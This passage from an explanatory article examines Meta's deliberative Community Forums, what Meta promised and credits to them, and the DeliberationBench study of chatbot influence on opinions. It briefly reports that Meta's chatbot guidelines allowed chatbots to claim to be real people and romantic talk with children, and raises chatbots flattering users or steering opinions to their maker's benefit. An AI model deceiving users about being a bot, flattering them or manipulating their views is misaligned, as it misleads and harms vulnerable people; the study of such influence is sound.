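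Some participants also tried a chatbot for the first time between the surveys. The share of Americans who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, and the shares in the other countries rose by 7 to 12 points. A good first experience could have improved people's views even if the discussion had no effect.

The agenda may have helped too, because it covered how chatbots should behave, which takes for granted that companies will offer them. A consultancy working for Meta also wrote educational materials for the event. An advisory committee checked the briefing for balance, but Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) point out in *DeliberationBench* that somebody still has to choose what goes into such materials, and that no process can be completely free of bias.

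Stanford published the control group's changes on the proposals but not on AI's positive impact, so it's impossible to say how much, if any, of the rise of 4 to 9 points came from the forum.

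## What Meta promised, what it changed and how outsiders judge it

Meta made its clearest promise in November 2022, before the first forum, when Harris wrote that the company would publish the results "along with a response and an explanation of any actions we'll take". The recommendations didn't bind Meta, so it could have kept this promise even if it rejected all of them, as long as it gave reasons.

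The results came out, but Meta's page on the metaverse forum contains no such response. On that page, updated in March 2026, Meta calls the forum "an important pilot to establish proof of concept" and doesn't go through the recommendations. In a single sentence on its general Community Forums page, Meta credits the forum with one product change.

Meta promised less for the generative AI forum. In June 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the forum in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, saying it would gather feedback on the principles people want new AI technologies to reflect. Democracy Technologies reported that when participants met in October, Meta had not committed to any particular use of the results. In April 2024 Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams "have been reviewing these findings as they can help plan for future work".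 She also said Meta would hold a similar forum in other regions, which it did that October.

More promises followed that event. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta would publish more about how it used the results and support independent researchers who wanted to study the data. The lab would also hold calls with participants from every past forum to tell them what came of their advice. For people who took part in December 2022, that call would have come more than two years after their forum.

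### Mute assist

Meta says the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in its decision to add mute assist, "a form of automatic speech detection in public worlds", to the tools available to creators on Horizon.

Meta began testing mute assist in October 2023, ten months after the forum. Each user sets a comfort level of off, low, medium or high. When someone else swears, the software either mutes the expletive automatically or shows a pop-up with a shortcut to the mute button. The feature applies to people the user doesn't know, according to Lokmat Times' *Meta's Horizon Worlds new feature lets you 'mute' people with foul language* (2023). The first test covered only certain worlds, and Meta warned that some users might not have access. In a later test, Meta added loudness detection.

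The link to the forum is plausible, since automatic speech detection was on the agenda. But the forum concentrated on members-only spaces, and Meta describes mute assist as a tool for public ones. Mute assist is also much milder than most of what participants supported. It spares the listener but takes no action against the speaker, or against a creator whose world keeps attracting abuse. It also can't help with harassment that doesn't involve speech.

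Outsiders can't judge whether the forum played a "direct role" without knowing what the Horizon team had already planned. Meta runs voice chat for strangers, so it had obvious reasons to build a swearing filter even without consulting 6,000 people. Its one-sentence account doesn't cover the team's earlier plans, so the claim may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

Meta also tested members-only worlds. MediaPost's *Meta Tests 'Members-Only' Features In Horizon Worlds, Despite Criticism* describes a trial in which selected creators moderated their own communities, with new features that included reports from members. Forum participants had wanted the platform owner to do more than that.

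### Horizon Worlds moves to phones

Horizon Worlds has since become mainly a mobile product. On 17 March 2026 Meta told users that from 15 June it would stop supporting the platform on its Quest headsets, though it would continue on phones and the web. It partly reversed the decision about a day later, after fans complained. Bosworth said that Horizon Worlds would stay in virtual reality "for the foreseeable future", with limited support and mainly for people already using existing games, according to Euronews' *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* (2026). Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* that worlds built on the newer Horizon Engine would still lose headset support.

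In September Meta announced that most worlds would move to a new app, Horizon Create, where people build and play mobile games with the help of AI tools. By November, some users found that the existing Horizon app no longer had a feed of worlds and now opened on the VR store.

The 2022 results are therefore much less useful to Meta now. The case for intervening in private worlds rested partly on how real harassment can feel in a headset, and a game on a phone is a different setting. Other companies that run virtual worlds could still use the results.

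### What Meta credits to the 2023 forum

Meta claims a broader influence for the generative AI forum. It says the results guided features "associated with transparency and disclosure", such as user notifications, and informed its strategy on what chatbots should remember. It says they also helped a team of design and product experts decide that AI agents should have a more neutral default. Meta doesn't name a product or give a date for any of these.

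Meta's most specific claim is about the neutral default, and it fits the results, since most participants wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default. The claim would be more convincing if Meta said which agents it meant and what the team would otherwise have chosen.

Notifications are harder to credit to the forum because Meta already had some. In September 2023, a month before participants met, Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) described information inside the new features that helped people understand when they were interacting with AI. It also warned that the answers might be inaccurate or inappropriate. The idea can't have come from the forum, though the forum could have influenced later notices or given Meta a reason to keep the ones it had.

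The claim about memory is even vaguer, because a forum can "inform" a strategy whether the company follows the results closely or somebody just circulates a summary. Meta says it deliberately asked about underlying values so that its teams could return to the answers as the technology changed. This is a sensible way to consult people about a product that may look different in a year. The drawback is that Meta never has to say when it will have acted on the advice, so nobody can say that it has failed to do so.

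### Romance and disclosure in Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots had allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The guidelines still allowed romantic role play with adults, and they didn't prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people.

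The forum's proposals on romance referred to "users" without mentioning age, so participants' ratings don't directly apply to the passages about children. But Meta says that participants stressed the need to consider vulnerable users and that this informed its product strategy. That concern seems unlikely to have had much influence on the people who approved these passages.

The comparison is more direct for adults. Most participants wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship, but Meta's guidelines allowed more. Participants were more evenly divided on romance for users who know they are talking to a chatbot. Meta could therefore reasonably have decided to leave that choice to adults, although it would have been siding with the smaller group.

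A label on the screen arguably meets participants' demand for at least one notice that a chatbot is a bot. But the label is less useful if the chatbot can then deny being one, particularly to someone who is confused or lonely.

These mismatches show that the forum didn't settle Meta's policy, but they don't explain why. Perhaps senior staff weighed the results and preferred a more engaging product, or the people who wrote the guidelines never saw the results. Harris promised a response in 2022. If Meta had made the same promise for 2023 and kept it, its response would have answered this kind of question.

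### The forums of 2024 and 2025

Meta held the next forum in October 2024, with participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. It was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Meta says 887 people took part, and a further 1,033 formed the control group, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

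Participants considered 19 proposals. As in 2023, they accepted AI that remembers past behaviour, provided that users have some control. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that they would rather make an active choice than have memory on by default or be asked only once. They also favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, and wanted users to know when this was happening. But after deliberating, fewer of them agreed that AI would make people feel less lonely.

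Two separate forums took place in the United States and India in November 2025. One was a Meta forum on AI wearables such as smart glasses. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports 550 participants, 300 of them American, while the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the American part gives 319. The other was an "industry-wide" forum on AI agents with 503 participants, in which Meta joined Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

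They were separate forums, with different subjects, sponsors and totals. Meta's March 2026 list included only the industry-wide forum, but by June it had an entry for each. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* also lists them separately.

At the industry-wide forum, participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk jobs and wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the user had to approve the final step. Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab says in the lab's *People Shaping AI* that more companies would join another forum in 2026.

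After deliberation, 86% of the American participants in the wearables forum thought that AI glasses should capture something only when the wearer tells them to, and 16% supported letting the glasses decide automatically. Opposition to automatic decisions rose from 55% to 73%. The next table gives the percentage of American participants who, after deliberation, supported each answer to who should decide how people use AI glasses.

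| Who should decide | In public | At work or school | In private |
|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 68 | 49 | 84 |
| The workplace or school | not asked | 80 | not asked |
| Governments | 39 | 36 | 15 |
| Companies | 24 | 34 | 15 |
| The AI assistant | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Nobody (no rules) | 24 | 17 | 45 |

Only 24% wanted companies to decide how people use the glasses in public, an awkward result for Meta, which makes such glasses and paid for the forum. Support for having no rules on public use fell from 36% to 24%. Meta says its wearables teams receive briefings on the findings but doesn't mention any resulting decision.

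The same report compares American participants' views of AI over time. The share who thought, after deliberation, that AI had a positive impact on their lives fell from 54.4% in 2023 to 47.2% in 2025. The lab calls this a drop of 9.7 percentage points, but it is 7.2. The lab also attributes the 2025 figure to the industry-wide forum, though the table beside it comes from the wearables report.

The figures from before deliberation fell further, from 49.8% in 2023 to 38.2% in 2025. American participants in 2025 were less positive about AI after a weekend of deliberation than those in 2023 had been beforehand. The two samples may differ in other ways, but the rise during each forum doesn't seem to be much of a guide to where public opinion is heading.

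### Follow-up and control of the agenda

The observer from Democracy Technologies found most participants in 2023 enthusiastic, but some were unsure why Meta was consulting them and what would happen to their answers. Meta hadn't decided what to do with the answers, so a better briefing could have cleared up only part of the confusion.

Governments also often agree only to "consider" what a deliberative process recommends, and some recommendations are never acted on. But voters can punish a government that ignores recommendations, while Meta's users have no comparable way to hold it to account. They can leave, but that is hard when their friends are on the platform, and most users never heard about the forum.

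Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, accepted that this was "a fair question" and said it was understandable that people would want proof that a company was "truly committed to using the results". Rose insisted that Meta's commitment was "very real". Democracy Technologies suggested that Meta should commit to a specific form of response before the next forum, which wouldn't require the company to obey the participants. Harris had already made roughly this kind of commitment in 2022, so keeping one seems harder than designing one.

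Meta has gone further with its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that rules on disputed content decisions. It has pledged to follow the board's rulings on individual cases unless doing so would break the law, and it funds the board through an irrevocable trust. The board's broader recommendations aren't binding, and Meta declined to follow one to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. Binding rulings are easier to arrange for a single post than for the design of a chatbot, which involves many decisions over several years. Still, the board shows that a company can choose to give up some power, which the forums don't require Meta to do.

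Another criticism concerns who chooses the questions. Canning Malkin, an independent researcher and a founding member of the Global Citizens' Assembly Network, told Democracy Technologies that governments rarely approach deliberation as neutral parties, and that they limit what a process can recommend before anyone has picked the experts or the participants. She sees agenda setting as a question of who holds power and how they want others to see it.

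This applies to Meta's forums too. In 2025 participants rated proposals on who should make the rules for AI glasses in public, but none of those proposals covered what the rules should be. A majority supported letting people decide for themselves, which suits Meta because it sells the glasses. The result might have looked different if participants had also rated a proposal that wearers must get permission before filming strangers, especially as they raised bystanders' privacy in their discussions. But Stanford helped to set the 2023 agenda, and Meta did put some uncomfortable options to participants, including government control of the glasses.

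The industry-wide forum makes it harder for one company to shape the questions around its own products. Outside organisations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, also vetted the forum's briefing materials. But companies that all sell or use AI agents may fail to ask whether the public wants agents at all, since none of them has much reason to raise the question.

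Stanford CDDRL's brief on the 2024 forum argues that as AI companies grow more powerful, public input becomes more essential for holding them accountable. Public input can help because critics can compare a company's conduct with the published results, as with the rules on romance, but it doesn't hold anyone accountable on its own.

Academic work on the data has mostly not examined whether Meta acted on the results. Gelauff and colleagues instead describe the platform, and Goyal and colleagues study how opinions change.

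### Using the 2023 results to test language models

Hewitt and colleagues used the 2023 forum for a different purpose, to assess whether AI chatbots' influence on people's opinions is healthy or manipulative. This is hard to judge from the direction opinions move, because people disagree about which direction is right. *DeliberationBench* therefore uses deliberative polls as the standard. It counts in a chatbot's favour if talking to it shifts opinions in much the same direction as a balanced deliberation did.

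The experiment used 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half of the topics came from the American part of Meta's forum and the rest from Stanford polls on climate, taxes, benefits and elections. The 4,088 participants, Americans recruited online, each rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six language models, and rated the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Three quarters of the participants discussed the topic they had rated, and the others, as a control group, talked to the model about travel.

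The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Individual ratings on the Meta questions moved up or down by an average of 1.30 points on the 0-to-10 scale. Proposals that had gained support in the 2023 forum also tended to gain it after a chat, and the association was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no such association in the control group. The six models had very similar effects.

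Opinions moved closer together on average after deliberation in the polls, but spread slightly further apart after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots tell users what they want to hear more than other people do, though their data can't confirm it. The increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so it may not come from discussing the topic.

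The main finding is encouraging, but the half of the benchmark that comes from Meta's forum is rather unreliable. Since deliberation had few significant effects in the United States, many of the American shifts in 2023 may have been noise or general drift. Noise would usually hide an association, so finding one anyway counts in the study's favour. The control group showed no association, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because that group was only about a third as large as the one that discussed the proposals.

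Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a match in direction doesn't mean chatbots and deliberation change minds in the same way. They warn that polls on a subject like AI go out of date quickly, and advise against training models to match the benchmark. They would be especially concerned if a model's influence differed from the poll in a way that benefited the company behind it.

A company could also benefit when its model agrees with the poll. If a sponsor's choice of questions or briefing had tilted the 2023 results towards accepting chatbots, a model that tilted its users the same way would score well. Meta built one of the six models and helped set the agenda for half of the topics. Llama performed much like its competitors, so there's no sign that Meta's two roles affected the result, but they give outsiders another reason to care how the company chooses its questions.
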